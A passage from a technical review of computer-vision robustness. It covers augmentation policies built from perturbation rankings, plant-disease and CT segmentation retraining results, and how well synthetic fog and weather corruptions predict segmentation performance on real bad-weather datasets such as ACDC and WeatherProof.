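Training on altered images was already a common remedy before anyone chose the alterations by ranking perturbations. GridMask (2020) removes a regular grid of squares from each training image so that a network cannot depend on any single region. Painting-by-Numbers (2020), which Kamann and Rother developed with colleagues after their benchmark, blends some training images with versions in which each class has a random flat colour. This makes colour and texture less reliable, so training favours the use of shape. Both methods alter images in the same way for every model, whereas targeted augmentation starts from one model's measured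 weaknesses.

### From a ranking to a training policy

The auditor has to decide which perturbations to train on, in what order to introduce them, and how often and how strongly to apply each one.

A large drop in mIoU is a good reason to retrain on a perturbation only if users will encounter it. Suppose 1% of the photographs that growers submit have no colour and 20% contain a strong shadow. For the plant model, loss of colour would then lower average mIoU by 0.01 × 0.2585 = 0.003, and shadow by 0.20 × 0.0326 = 0.007. Shadow would deserve more attention, although grayscale lowered mIoU eight times as much per image.

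The exact share of each perturbation may matter less than its presence. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained image classifiers on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. As the share of impulse noise in the mixture fell, the error on images with impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero. If the plant study had divided its altered images in proportion to the drop in score from each perturbation, 60% would have been grayscale, 19% fog, 14% dropout and 8% shadow. The classifier result suggests that a more even division would also work, and would leave room for plenty of unaltered images to protect the clean score.

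Severity should vary during training, because a model that sees only one density of fog may learn to handle only that density. A sensible range runs from barely visible to the strongest level expected in use. Above that level, the masks start to include lesions that nobody could see in the altered image, and the loss then rewards guessing. For dropout, the auditor also has to decide whether the loss should include the pixels behind the blocks. Including them trains the model to continue a lesion across a gap, while excluding them trains it only to ignore the block. The auditor should use the same rule in training and scoring.

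Developers often start with mild changes, since a sudden switch to heavily altered images can produce large losses that overwrite useful features. In the plant study, Chaurakoti and Kar started with mild changes to geometry and appearance, then added stronger shadow, haze, blur, noise, contrast changes and partial occlusion. They did not state the probabilities or severities, or compare this order with using all the perturbations from the start.

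### The plant study's retraining

Chaurakoti and Kar retrained all three of their selected models on this policy, with the same outline-focused loss as before. They report scores under perturbation before and after retraining only for the DeepLabV3+ model they had used for the ranking. They retested 16 of the original 18 perturbations, leaving out the two flips, and the ranks in the table cover those 16.

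| Condition | mIoU before | mIoU after | Drop before | Remaining gap | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7066 | 0.7165 | – | – | – | – |
| Grayscale | 0.4481 | 0.6375 | 0.2585 | 0.0790 | 1 | 1 |
| Fog | 0.6246 | 0.7153 | 0.0820 | 0.0012 | 2 | 15 |
| Coarse dropout | 0.6476 | 0.6832 | 0.0590 | 0.0333 | 3 | 2 |
| Shadow | 0.6740 | 0.7096 | 0.0326 | 0.0069 | 4 | 9 |
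| Noise | 0.6821 | 0.6988 | 0.0244 | 0.0177 | 5 | 3 |
| Blur | 0.6857 | 0.6997 | 0.0209 | 0.0168 | 6 | 4 |
| Perspective | 0.6906 | 0.7000 | 0.0160 | 0.0165 | 7 | 5 |
| Darkening | 0.6951 | 0.7059 | 0.0115 | 0.0106 | 8 | 6 |

After retraining, the model scores 0.7165 on clean images and 0.7153 on foggy ones, a gap of 0.0012, so retraining removed almost all of the damage from fog. Fog fell from second to fifteenth in the failure ranking, and only the affine change ranks lower. A failure ranking therefore applies only to the model it was measured on. Anyone planning a second round of retraining should measure the drops again, and for this model would now look at dropout and noise before fog.

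Outline accuracy also recovered. In fog, the gap in Boundary-F1 shrank from 0.0925 to 0.0010. In grayscale, the gap is still 0.0802, about a third of the new clean value of 0.2352. Perspective has the third-largest gap, at 0.0292, slightly more than before retraining.

The policy did not narrow every gap. Every perturbed score rose, but the clean score also rose, by 0.0099. The score under perspective changes rose by 0.0094, so its gap grew slightly. The gaps for brightening and higher contrast also grew, from about 0.005 to 0.008 and from 0.003 to 0.008, respectively. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but a higher score under a perturbation does not by itself mean that the model has become more robust to it.

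The retrained model scored 0.6375 on grayscale photographs, so at least that score is possible without colour. The original clean score was 0.7066, so missing information can explain at most 0.7066 − 0.6375 = 0.069 of the original 0.2585 drop on grayscale. The other 0.189, or 73%, came from what the original model had learned. The same reasoning suggests that the test fog hid almost nothing the model needed.

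Dropout is different because its blocks hide tissue. With the illustrative lesion sizes used earlier, blocks covering about 15% of each image would explain the whole remaining gap of 0.033. If they covered less, further training might still help.

### What the plant result leaves unexplained

The retrained model has had more training than the original and has also seen altered images. Chaurakoti and Kar did not train a comparison model for the same extra time on ordinary images, so they cannot separate the two effects.

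Extra training alone may explain the gain in clean score. Chaurakoti and Kar had earlier trained copies of this model on 10% to 75% of the data without the policy, and those copies reached clean scores between 0.7135 and 0.7167, a range that includes the 0.7165 reached after targeted augmentation. The gain would also be half as large if measured from the model's other published clean score, 0.7114.

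Extra training is a poor explanation for the gain in fog, however. The score in fog rose by 0.0907, nine times as much as the clean score, and ordinary photographs would probably not teach a model to segment images with synthetic fog. Some part of the policy very likely caused most of the gain. The ranking may not have been necessary, though, because a developer who picked common augmentations from a software library without measuring anything might well have included fog, shadow and dropout. Chaurakoti and Kar did not test such an untargeted policy.

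They also ranked the perturbations and tested the retrained model on the same kinds of change, apparently using the same validation photographs. The result shows that training on synthetic haze can teach a model to handle synthetic fog, but it provides little evidence of how the model would handle a change it wasn't trained on.

Grayscale could have been such evidence, but it is unclear whether the model was retrained on it. Chaurakoti and Kar give grayscale their highest retraining priority in a table, yet their description of the policy does not mention it, though the description may be incomplete. If they left grayscale out, a gain of 0.19 would be an impressive case of transfer from other perturbations. It would also be plausible, because haze makes colours paler and so discourages reliance on them. If they included it, the gain is the expected effect of training on grayscale images,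 and the gap of 0.079 that remains is a stronger hint that some lesions are invisible without colour. The training code would show whether grayscale was included.

### Help for similar perturbations

Mintun and colleagues found, in work on image classification, that augmentation helps mainly with similar perturbations. In one small experiment without motion blur in the training data, training on geometric changes still improved results on blurred images, but training on colour changes did not. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid copies of a shifted picture look like blur.

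To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues used the internal features of a classifier. If $\hat{f}(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, the effect of a change $t$ is the average shift it causes in the features,

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big].$$

They then calculated how close the training changes $a$ come to the average effect of a test corruption $c$:

$$d = \min_{a}\ \big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

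The formula measures the distance to the closest training change and ignores how common that change is, which fits the result that a small share of impulse noise was enough. Mintun and colleagues tried all 512 subsets of nine basic changes, five to geometry and four to colour. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error, so the models usually made fewer mistakes when their training included something similar to the corruption. Brightness was an exception.

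Next, they built ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C and set the severities so that the new set was about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary model. The table shows by how many percentage points several published methods reduced error on each set.

| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
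| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and it lost nearly all of its advantage on the new set of corruptions. AugMix blends copies of an image after random chains of edits, and it kept more than half of its advantage. Mintun and colleagues attribute the difference to breadth, since a method that produces many kinds of change is more likely to produce something close to a new corruption. An auditor who retrains on only four perturbations gives up some of that breadth. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as developers hold back test images.

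The plant results fit this pattern. After subtraction of the 0.0099 gain on clean images, scores improved by 0.026 to 0.18 under grayscale, fog, dropout and shadow, and by no more than 0.007 under any other perturbation. But the other perturbations had done little damage before retraining, so scores under them had less room to improve.

### Updating the policy during training

A ranking goes out of date as the model learns, so some researchers measure the model's weaknesses repeatedly during training. Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2025) do this for segmentation in *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation*. Their sensitivity analysis is ten times faster on average than previous methods and needs about 200 times less storage. Shen, Zheng and colleagues developed an earlier version for self-driving cars. The 2024 preprint, *Sensitivity-Informed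 Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, describes the steps.

Training starts with a warm-up on clean images. The program then tests the model on 24 simple "basis" perturbations, which include making one colour channel lighter or darker, changing hue or saturation, blur, noise and small geometric changes. For a channel value $v$ and a severity $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, lightening and darkening are

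$$v' = 255\,\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,v \qquad \text{and} \qquad v' = (1-\alpha)\,v.$$

Lightening all three channels equally adds white fog that does not vary with depth, with a transmission of $1-\alpha$. Darkening them equally applies the shadow formula to the whole image, and reducing saturation to zero makes the image grayscale. The basis set therefore approximates three of the plant study's four worst perturbations, but contains nothing like dropout.

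At each severity it tests, the program records mIoU and Kernel Inception Distance (KID), the measure of how much the images have changed. Zheng and colleagues combine the two in a curve,

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{\mathrm{mIoU}(0) - \mathrm{mIoU}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{mIoU}(0) - \mathrm{mIoU}(1)} - \frac{\mathrm{KID}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{KID}(1)} + 2\alpha.$$

The curve $g$ starts at 0, ends at 2, and climbs steeply where a small change to the images causes a large loss of accuracy. The program searches for a fixed number $L$ of severities that maximize the smallest step in $g$ between neighbouring levels. If $g$ rises throughout, these levels are evenly spaced along $g$, in steps of $2/L$. In a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, Zheng and colleagues accordingly describe the chosen severities as "evenly difficult" for the model.

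Suppose that halfway up the severity scale, 80% of a model's total mIoU loss has occurred, while KID has reached only 40% of its maximum. Then $g(0.5) = 0.8 - 0.4 + 1 = 1.4$. If $g$ is a straight line on either side of that point, the four levels are at severities of 0.18, 0.36, 0.58 and 1. Even spacing would put them at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The method puts more of the training in the milder range, where this model loses most of its accuracy.

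During training, the program draws from these levels, favouring the ones on which the model does worst, and periodically recalculates the curves. It makes the altered images as it needs them, because storing them in advance at five levels would take up to 120 extra copies of the dataset.

The preprint compares the method with other augmentations on Cityscapes:

| Training method | mIoU, PSPNet | mIoU, SegFormer |
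|---|---|---|
| Simple augmentations (baseline) | 35.7 | 48.4 |
| RandAugment | 45.2 | 53.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 45.7 | 53.8 |
| AugMix | 66.7 | 73.4 |
| AutoAugment | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| Best earlier method | 69.9 | 76.3 |
| Sensitivity-guided | 71.8 | 76.3 |

RandAugment and TrivialAugment choose common edits at random, while AutoAugment uses a policy optimised by search for clean accuracy. The sensitivity-guided method scored highest with both models, beating the best earlier method by two points with PSPNet but by only 0.03 with SegFormer.

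The much larger gains over the baseline are hard to interpret. Kamann and Rother's PSPNet reached 78.8 on clean Cityscapes images, more than twice this baseline, so the baseline models were probably far from fully trained. The 24-point gap between RandAugment and AutoAugment is also surprising, since the two methods use similar edits, and might come from differences in the training set-up. The two-point lead over the best earlier method is a fairer estimate of what the sensitivity measurements add.

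Zheng and colleagues also report in the preprint that the method improved results on synthetically perturbed images by up to 34.8%, including images with perturbations that were absent from training. In the 2025 paper, they report better robustness than leading augmentation methods on both real and synthetic data. This is encouraging evidence that training on a broad set of simple perturbations can improve robustness to others, as Mintun and colleagues' results would suggest.

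### Realistic and random shadows

Whether training on a perturbation helps can depend on how a program draws it. A direct comparison comes from ShadowCast, an October 2026 method that adds shadows beside buildings and trees in aerial images. It takes the outline of the buildings and trees from the training mask, shifts it eight pixels in each of eight directions, and finds the direction where the ground is darkest, which is probably where existing shadows point. It then darkens a copy of the outline shifted 5 to 30 pixels in roughly that direction.

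Yoon and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ three times with each method on three sets of aerial images and report the average mIoU:

| Added to training | Vaihingen | Potsdam | LoveDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.53 | 82.95 | 43.29 |
| RandomShadow | 78.36 | 83.15 | 43.67 |
| PlasmaShadow | 76.98 | 82.37 | 44.01 |
| ShadowCast, random direction | 78.14 | 83.13 | 43.61 |
| ShadowCast | 78.46 | 83.32 | 44.89 |
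| Horizontal flips, no shadows | 78.62 | 84.00 | 43.81 |

Retraining with PlasmaShadow lowered the score on Vaihingen and Potsdam and raised it on LoveDA. The function darkens the whole image in a cloudy pattern, which looks little like the shadow of a building. An auditor who used it to fix a model's weakness to shadow could have made the model worse.

RandomShadow, which darkens random polygons, did almost as well as ShadowCast on Vaihingen. The difference of 0.10 is smaller than the variation of 0.19 between ShadowCast's training runs. On LoveDA, ShadowCast led by 1.2 points, and shadows in random directions did much worse than shadows in the estimated direction. Realistic placement seems to help on some images. But Yoon and colleagues chose ShadowCast's settings because they scored best on these same benchmarks. Its LoveDA score ranged from 43.70 to 44.58 across 13 slightly different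 settings, so part of its lead probably comes from this selection.

The last row of the table shows that flipping images horizontally, which has nothing to do with shadow, raised the score more than ShadowCast did on two of the three datasets. A better overall score after shadow training is therefore weak evidence that the model handles shadow better. Adding ShadowCast to the flips still raised the scores by a further 0.3 to 2.1 points.

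For a more specific test, Yoon and colleagues marked the real shadows in ten test images from each dataset and scored the shaded and sunlit areas separately:

| Dataset | Gain in shadow | Gain outside shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Vaihingen | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Potsdam | 0.42 | 1.35 |
| LoveDA | 0.31 | 0.55 |

Retraining raised scores in both sunlit and shaded areas on every dataset, but the gains were larger outside the shadows. On Vaihingen, the difference between sunlit and shaded areas grew slightly, from 24.9 points to 25.1. If the method worked mainly by teaching the model about shadow, the shaded areas should have improved most. More variety in the training images is a likelier explanation for much of the improvement. The evidence is weak either way, because scores for the shaded areas varied by about a point between training runs of the ordinary model, which is more than any of the gains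 there.

### The cost to clean images

Retraining did not reduce the plant model's score on clean images, but heavier augmentation can. *Pre-Deployment Robustness Stress Testing for CT Segmentation Systems* (Kang, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested an augmentation policy called RAMP on CT scans of organs. RAMP combines flips, mild warping and intensity changes, and applies several corruptions, chosen at random from a set of 13, to 85% of the training scans. The baseline is nnU-Net, a version of U-Net that configures itself for each dataset. The test used the same 13 corruptions at five severities.

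| Scans | Training | Clean Dice | Corrupted Dice | Gap | Worst-case Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five organs | nnU-Net | 0.874 | 0.610 | 0.264 | 0.001 |
| Five organs | RAMP | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.064 | 0.439 |
| AbdomenCT-1K | nnU-Net | 0.923 | 0.633 | 0.290 | 0.000 |
| AbdomenCT-1K | RAMP | 0.859 | 0.789 | 0.070 | 0.382 |

Kang and colleagues calculated the worst-case score by averaging each patient's lowest score under any corruption. The ordinary model failed completely on at least one corruption for nearly every patient, and RAMP prevented most of these failures. However, RAMP scored about 0.06 lower than the ordinary model on clean scans, so a hospital with consistently good scans might reasonably prefer the ordinary model.

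Reporting only the gap between clean and perturbed scores would make RAMP look better than it is. On the five-organ scans, the gap shrank by 0.200, but 0.058 of that came from the lower clean score. A report should therefore list both scores beside the gap.

RAMP's benefit was also concentrated in a few corruptions. For each corruption, Kang and colleagues compared it with the best of four other training methods. On the five-organ scans, RAMP had a Dice score of 0.702 against 0.293 under salt-and-pepper noise and 0.770 against 0.582 under stripes. It scored lower under blur, with 0.776 against 0.863, and under speckle noise, with 0.791 against 0.877. RAMP did worse on seven of the 13 corruptions, all of which the other methods handled fairly well.

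This is a good argument for ranking the perturbations first. A policy limited to the six kinds that caused serious failures might have kept most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks, although Kang and colleagues did not test one. The share of scans altered also matters. When they corrupted 30% of scans instead of 85%, clean Dice rose from 0.804 to 0.854 on the five-organ set but fell slightly on AbdomenCT-1K, from 0.897 to 0.890.

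They also tested whether RAMP helps with corruptions it has not trained on. They left out one kind at a time, retrained the model and tested it on the missing kind. On the five-organ scans, the eight Dice scores ranged from 0.781 to 0.818, which they interpret as general tolerance to poor image quality. But six of these scores are higher than those of the full RAMP model, which had trained on the missing corruption. For one kind of noise, for example, the model scored 0.816 without having seen it, while the full model scored 0.649. Leaving a corruption out of training should not improve the score on it that much. The two tests may have used different severities, or the leave-one-out scores may come from clean scans, since they are close to RAMP's clean Dice. Until the difference is explained, the experiment is weak evidence of transfer.

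Like Mintun and colleagues, later segmentation researchers found that training on a perturbation usually helps with that perturbation. They have produced much less evidence on whether it helps with dissimilar ones, and the sensitivity-guided method has the most promising results so far.

### Controls for a convincing test

To show that the ranking itself is useful, an auditor needs three retrained models that start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps. One trains on ordinary images only. Another trains on perturbations drawn at random from the whole list of candidates. The last trains on the top-ranked perturbations. The two augmented models should see the same share of altered images, at comparable severities. Let $S_0$ be the original model's score under a perturbation, and let $S_E$, $S_U$ and $S_T$ be the scores after extra training, untargeted augmentation and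 targeted augmentation. The total gain then splits into three parts:

$$S_T - S_0 = \underbrace{(S_E - S_0)}_{\text{extra training}} + \underbrace{(S_U - S_E)}_{\text{augmentation in general}} + \underbrace{(S_T - S_U)}_{\text{use of the ranking}}.$$

For fog in the plant study, only the total of 0.0907 is known. If random selection had already produced 0.08 of it, the ranking would have contributed little. The auditor should calculate the same breakdown for the clean score, because a policy could improve results in fog while worsening them on ordinary photographs.

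The auditor should rank the perturbations and tune the policy on one set of photographs, then compare the finished models on another. All the methods should get the same amount of tuning. Each model needs several training runs with different random seeds, because scores vary from run to run. With three seeds, the three conditions take nine retrainings, which is practical with a schedule as short as the plant study's.

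To test whether the policy helps with unfamiliar fog, the auditor retrains the model without fog, haze or anything similar, then measures its score in fog. A model trained with the full policy should score at least as well on the same images. If it doesn't, the results have the same kind of inconsistency as the CT results. A milder test keeps fog in the training but makes the test images with different software, such as depth-based fog for a model trained on random clouds. If the score falls sharply with the new software, the model has learned features specific to one fog generator.

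## Checking synthetic results against real images

Auditors who test a model on synthetic fog usually want to know how it will perform in real fog. If the model that does better in synthetic fog also does better in real fog, a developer can use the test to choose between models, even if both perform far worse in real fog. An engineer deciding whether a car may drive in fog also needs to know how much the model will miss.

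### What a fair comparison needs

Ideally, a camera would photograph the same scene in clear weather and in fog, so that one mask fits both images. The auditor would then add synthetic fog of the same density to the clear photograph and compare how much the real and synthetic fog each reduce a model's segmentation accuracy. Repeating this for a few dozen models would show whether they rank in the same order under synthetic fog as under real fog.

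For street scenes, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, collected roughly matching pairs of real images. They filmed Swiss roads in fog, rain and snow and at night, drove the same routes again on clear days, and matched the frames by GPS. Their dataset, also called ACDC, has 4,006 labelled images of bad conditions, including 1,000 of fog, and uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the foggy image, then used the clear image and the video to fill in the rest, which took 3.3 hours per image on average. As with synthetic fog, the masks therefore include some objects that the fog hides.

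The pairs are not exact, however. GPS matches the position only approximately, and traffic changes between drives. The camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it in clear weather. The original release also had masks only for the bad conditions, as *BTSeg* (2023) points out. Researchers therefore often compare a model's score on clear Cityscapes images with its score on foggy ACDC images, which changes the place and the camera as well as the weather.

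Matching the density of real fog is also difficult. *FogDrive* (2026) lists the real fog in ACDC and other datasets as uncalibrated, so there is no known visibility in metres to copy. As a partial solution, Dai and colleagues trained a small network on synthetic fog to estimate the attenuation coefficient, then applied it to real photographs. When people chose the foggier of two real images, they agreed with the network in 89.3% of 10,400 pairs. This was a fairly easy test because the images in each pair were at least 20 percentiles apart in the network's ranking. An auditor could still use such a network to sort real images into light and dense fog.

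### Choosing between models

Agnihotri and colleagues made the largest comparison of synthetic and real conditions for segmentation. They scored Cityscapes-trained models on 15 synthetic corruptions of the Cityscapes validation images, at severity three of five, and on the real images in ACDC. Their Cityscapes list has 26 combinations of a design and a feature extractor, from U-Net to recent designs such as Mask2Former and InternImage.

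If model $m$ scores $x_m$ on the synthetic images and $y_m$ on the real ones, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over models, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})(y_m-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})^2\ \sum_m (y_m-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The last column of the table is a rough 95% range for 26 independent models.

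| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The average over all corruptions is thus a reasonable guide to which models do well on real images taken in bad conditions. The result also holds for metrics other than mIoU, with correlations between 0.782 and 0.858 for mean class accuracy and between 0.688 and 0.767 for pixel accuracy.

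Scores on synthetic fog predicted scores on real fog poorly. A straight-line fit to the synthetic scores accounted for 12% of the variation in real scores for fog (the squared correlation), compared with 75% for snow. Synthetic frost, which overlays a partly transparent picture of frost, accounted for 46% of the variation in real fog scores. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may change images in moderately similar ways. But the uncertainty ranges for frost and fog overlap, and the true ranges are probably wider because many of the models are different sizes of the same design. The advantage of frost needs confirmation on other models before anyone uses frost as a fog test.

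The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter and so does little to imitate a dark street lit by headlights.

The fog result applies only to the depthless cloud version described earlier. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes that kind of fog as a stress test rather than a physical simulation. Results with depth-based fog might better predict results in real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues leave depth-based corruptions and other severities to future work.

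Part of the correlation could also reflect general quality, because a good model tends to score well on any test. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, by the same research group, found some correlation between clean scores and worst-case scores under corruption. If $c$ is the clean score, the correlation that remains after allowing for it is

$$r_{xy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}.$$

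If the clean score has a correlation of 0.8 with both the synthetic and the real scores, the overall correlation of 0.759 falls to 0.33 after controlling for the clean score. A developer could then choose a model almost as well from clean scores alone. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report this comparison, although they have the scores to make it.

### The size of a real drop

Even a perfect correlation between synthetic and real scores would not show how far scores drop in real conditions. Suppose three models all score 80 on clear images. They score 70, 65 and 60 in synthetic fog and 50, 40 and 30 in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, but the real drops are 2.5 to 3 times as large as the synthetic ones.

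Snow has the highest correlation in the table, but synthetic snow can greatly exaggerate how much real snow lowers a model's score. Kamann and Rother's DeepLabV3+ scored 18.8 in synthetic snow and 64.1 in synthetic fog, averaged over severities. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a version of DeepLabV3+ trained on Cityscapes, which scored 42.0 in real snow and 45.7 in real fog. The two versions may use different feature extractors, but that is unlikely to explain why the gap between snow and fog was 45 points on synthetic images and less than four on real ones. A failure ranking based on the synthetic images would therefore make snow look much more urgent relative to fog than it was on real roads.

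The low score in real fog does not come from fog alone. Sakaridis and colleagues also trained DeepLabV3+ separately on ACDC's real images of each condition, about 400 at a time, and tested every version in fog:

| Training images | mIoU in real fog |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 45.7 |
| ACDC, night | 58.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 59.2 |
| ACDC, rain | 65.2 |
| ACDC, fog | 68.7 |

Training on foggy images raised the score by 23.0 points, and training on rainy images raised it by 19.5, so most of the improvement did not require foggy images. Rain and fog both come with grey skies and weak contrast, which may explain some of this. But the model also adapted to Swiss roads and to the camera, so attributing the whole difference between Cityscapes and ACDC to fog overestimates the damage fog does.

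*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) provides a better baseline, REIN, which builds on a large pretrained vision model and was fine-tuned on ACDC's clear images. On the validation images, it scored 83.5 in fog and 78.6 in clear weather. This doesn't mean that fog helps, because the two sets of images may not be equally difficult. Adding real images of all the bad conditions to the training set raised the fog score by only two points. Ordinary fog on familiar roads is no longer a serious weakness for this model, but its score at night was still only 57.8.

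### Training on synthetic fog

Researchers first used two small collections of real photographs to test whether synthetic fog is useful for training. Foggy Driving has 101 labelled images, about half taken with a phone around Zurich and half from the web. Foggy Zurich has 3,808 images taken from a car, and 40 of them, all in dense fog, have masks.

In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019), Hahner, Dai and colleagues compared Foggy Cityscapes with their own dataset, Foggy Synscapes, which adds fog to 25,000 computer-rendered street scenes with known exact depth. They fine-tuned RefineNet, a convolutional network already trained on clear Cityscapes images. The last row of the table is from Dai and colleagues, who also used unlabelled photographs of real fog.

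| Fine-tuning images | Foggy Driving | Foggy Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 34.6 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 498 images | 46.1 | 36.9 |
| Foggy Synscapes, 24,500 images | 48.4 | 40.3 |
| Foggy Synscapes, 498 images | 48.6 | 42.7 |
| Both synthetic sources | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| Synthetic fog and unlabelled real fog | 49.8 | 46.8 |

Every kind of synthetic fog helped, and fine-tuning on 498 rendered images worked at least as well as fine-tuning on 24,500. Hahner and colleagues conclude that the quality of the fog matters more than the number of images. That is plausible, but they did not fine-tune a model on the same rendered streets without fog, so some of the gain could come from the new scenes. Denser fog was less useful, and at a visibility of 50 or 100 metres the fine-tuned model sometimes scored below the original.

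With so few test images, rare classes have a large influence on the result. On Foggy Driving, combining the two synthetic sources raised mIoU by 6.4 points. The IoU for buses rose from 9.6 to 42.3 and for trains from 45.4 to 82.2, and these two classes account for 3.7 of the 6.4 points. The IoU for people fell from 60.9 to 57.5, so a developer of self-driving cars might reasonably consider the overall change a bad trade.

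Small gains are also uncertain. Hahner and colleagues found that Foggy Cityscapes raised RefineNet's score on Foggy Zurich by 2.3 points, but Dai and colleagues found a gain of only 1.1 points with the same network and the same kind of fog.

To use the unlabelled photographs, Dai and colleagues worked from light fog to dense fog. In the two-stage version of their method, they fine-tuned the model on images with light synthetic fog, then used it to label real photographs of light fog. They then trained it on these photographs and on images with dense synthetic fog. The best version adds a third stage and artificially thickens the fog in the real photographs. It gained 12.2 points on Foggy Zurich and 5.5 on Foggy Driving, whose images come from other cameras.

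ACDC later provided a much larger test, with 500 foggy images. RefineNet scored 46.4 without any foggy training images and 45.6 after fine-tuning on Foggy Cityscapes, so the earlier gain from synthetic fog alone disappeared. A version trained on both synthetic and unlabelled real fog scored 51.2, but GCMA, a model adapted to night scenes, scored 52.4 on the same foggy images. Foggy Zurich and ACDC share a camera model and a region, so training on similar images may again explain part of the apparent improvement in fog.

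Recent results are also mixed. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that a detector trained on clear images slightly outperformed two trained on synthetic fog when all three were tested on real fog. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* reports that adding synthetic bad-weather images to REIN's training data raised its score on ACDC by 1.39 points, while adding real bad-weather images raised it by 3.18. The synthetic images helped most in clear weather, where the score rose by 3.15 points, so much of the benefit probably comes from more varied training data.

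Some developers now use synthetic weather only to prepare a model for real images. *LiDSeg* (2026) trains first on synthetic pairs of clear and degraded images, then on ACDC's real masks. It reaches 75.07% on the ACDC test set, about the same as HRNet, a heavy network trained with the real masks. That score alone does not show how much the synthetic stage contributed.

### Paired photographs of real weather

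WeatherProof is a better dataset for measuring how much real weather lowers segmentation scores. *WeatherProof* (2023) introduced it with 147,800 training images and 26,200 test images, selected so that the clear and degraded photographs in each pair show almost the same scene. One mask can label both photographs, so nearly all of the difference in score comes from the weather. *WeatherProof* (2024) contrasts this with ACDC, where the scene changes between the two photographs.

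WeatherProof's ten classes include trees, buildings, roads, sky and several kinds of ground, but no people or vehicles. A model could therefore score well on this dataset and still miss a pedestrian in fog.

*A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (Chai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset for a competition on segmentation in bad weather. Its training method requires masks only for the clear images. A "teacher" network labels a lightly altered version of each degraded photograph, and only pixels labelled with a confidence of at least 0.95 are kept. A "student" network learns to produce the same labels on two versions of the photograph that are heavily altered, for example by blurring or removing colour. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

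Training on clear images alone gave an mIoU of 0.69. Adding the unlabelled degraded images raised it to 0.79, and combining predictions from several altered copies of each test image raised it to 0.80. Like the Foggy Zurich results, this suggests that real bad-weather photographs are useful for training even without masks. Chai and colleagues do not report separate scores for the clear and degraded test images, so the remaining gap between the two is unknown, although this dataset is designed to measure it.

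Chai and colleagues list a mean Dice score equal to the mIoU in each of the three cases. Dice is higher than IoU for any class that a model gets partly right, so one of the two columns is almost certainly wrong. If the listed values are Dice scores, the final mIoU would be about 0.67, assuming the model did equally well on every class.

*Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the same track of the competition that scored 59.9% on the official test set, 6.5 points below its validation score. The largest SegFormer's score fell by 16.1 points between validation and test. Xu and colleagues describe the conditions as blur, darkness, snow, haze and glare, while Chai and colleagues describe rain, fog and snow, so the two entries may not be directly comparable. The large falls are still a good reason to put all the photographs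 of one place in the same set when dividing a dataset. If nearly identical views are in both the training and validation sets, a model can score well by recognising the place.

### New crops and new labels

Chaurakoti and Kar did not test their plant models on paired photographs of real fog or shadow, but they did apply the retrained models to two other farm datasets. The results show how poorly robustness to synthetic changes can carry over to new places and tasks. The table lists the best result in each case, before and after further training on all the new dataset's labelled training images.

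| Dataset | mIoU, no adaptation | mIoU, adapted | Boundary-F1, no adaptation | Boundary-F1, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat rust | 0.5186 | 0.5892 | 0.0482 | 0.2195 |
| Crop and weed | 0.1090 | 0.4573 | 0.0257 | 0.2216 |

The change in wheat rust is mainly in appearance, and comparing the wheat rust score of 0.5186 with the original clean score of about 0.72 exaggerates its effect. Even the adapted model reached only 0.5892, which suggests that the wheat images are harder for these models in any case. The loss is 0.07 when measured against the adapted score, rather than 0.20.

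An easy background could also keep mIoU near 0.5 while the model finds very little rust, as in the earlier grayscale example. The very low Boundary-F1 fits this explanation, although Chaurakoti and Kar show examples where the unadapted models roughly locate the diseased areas.

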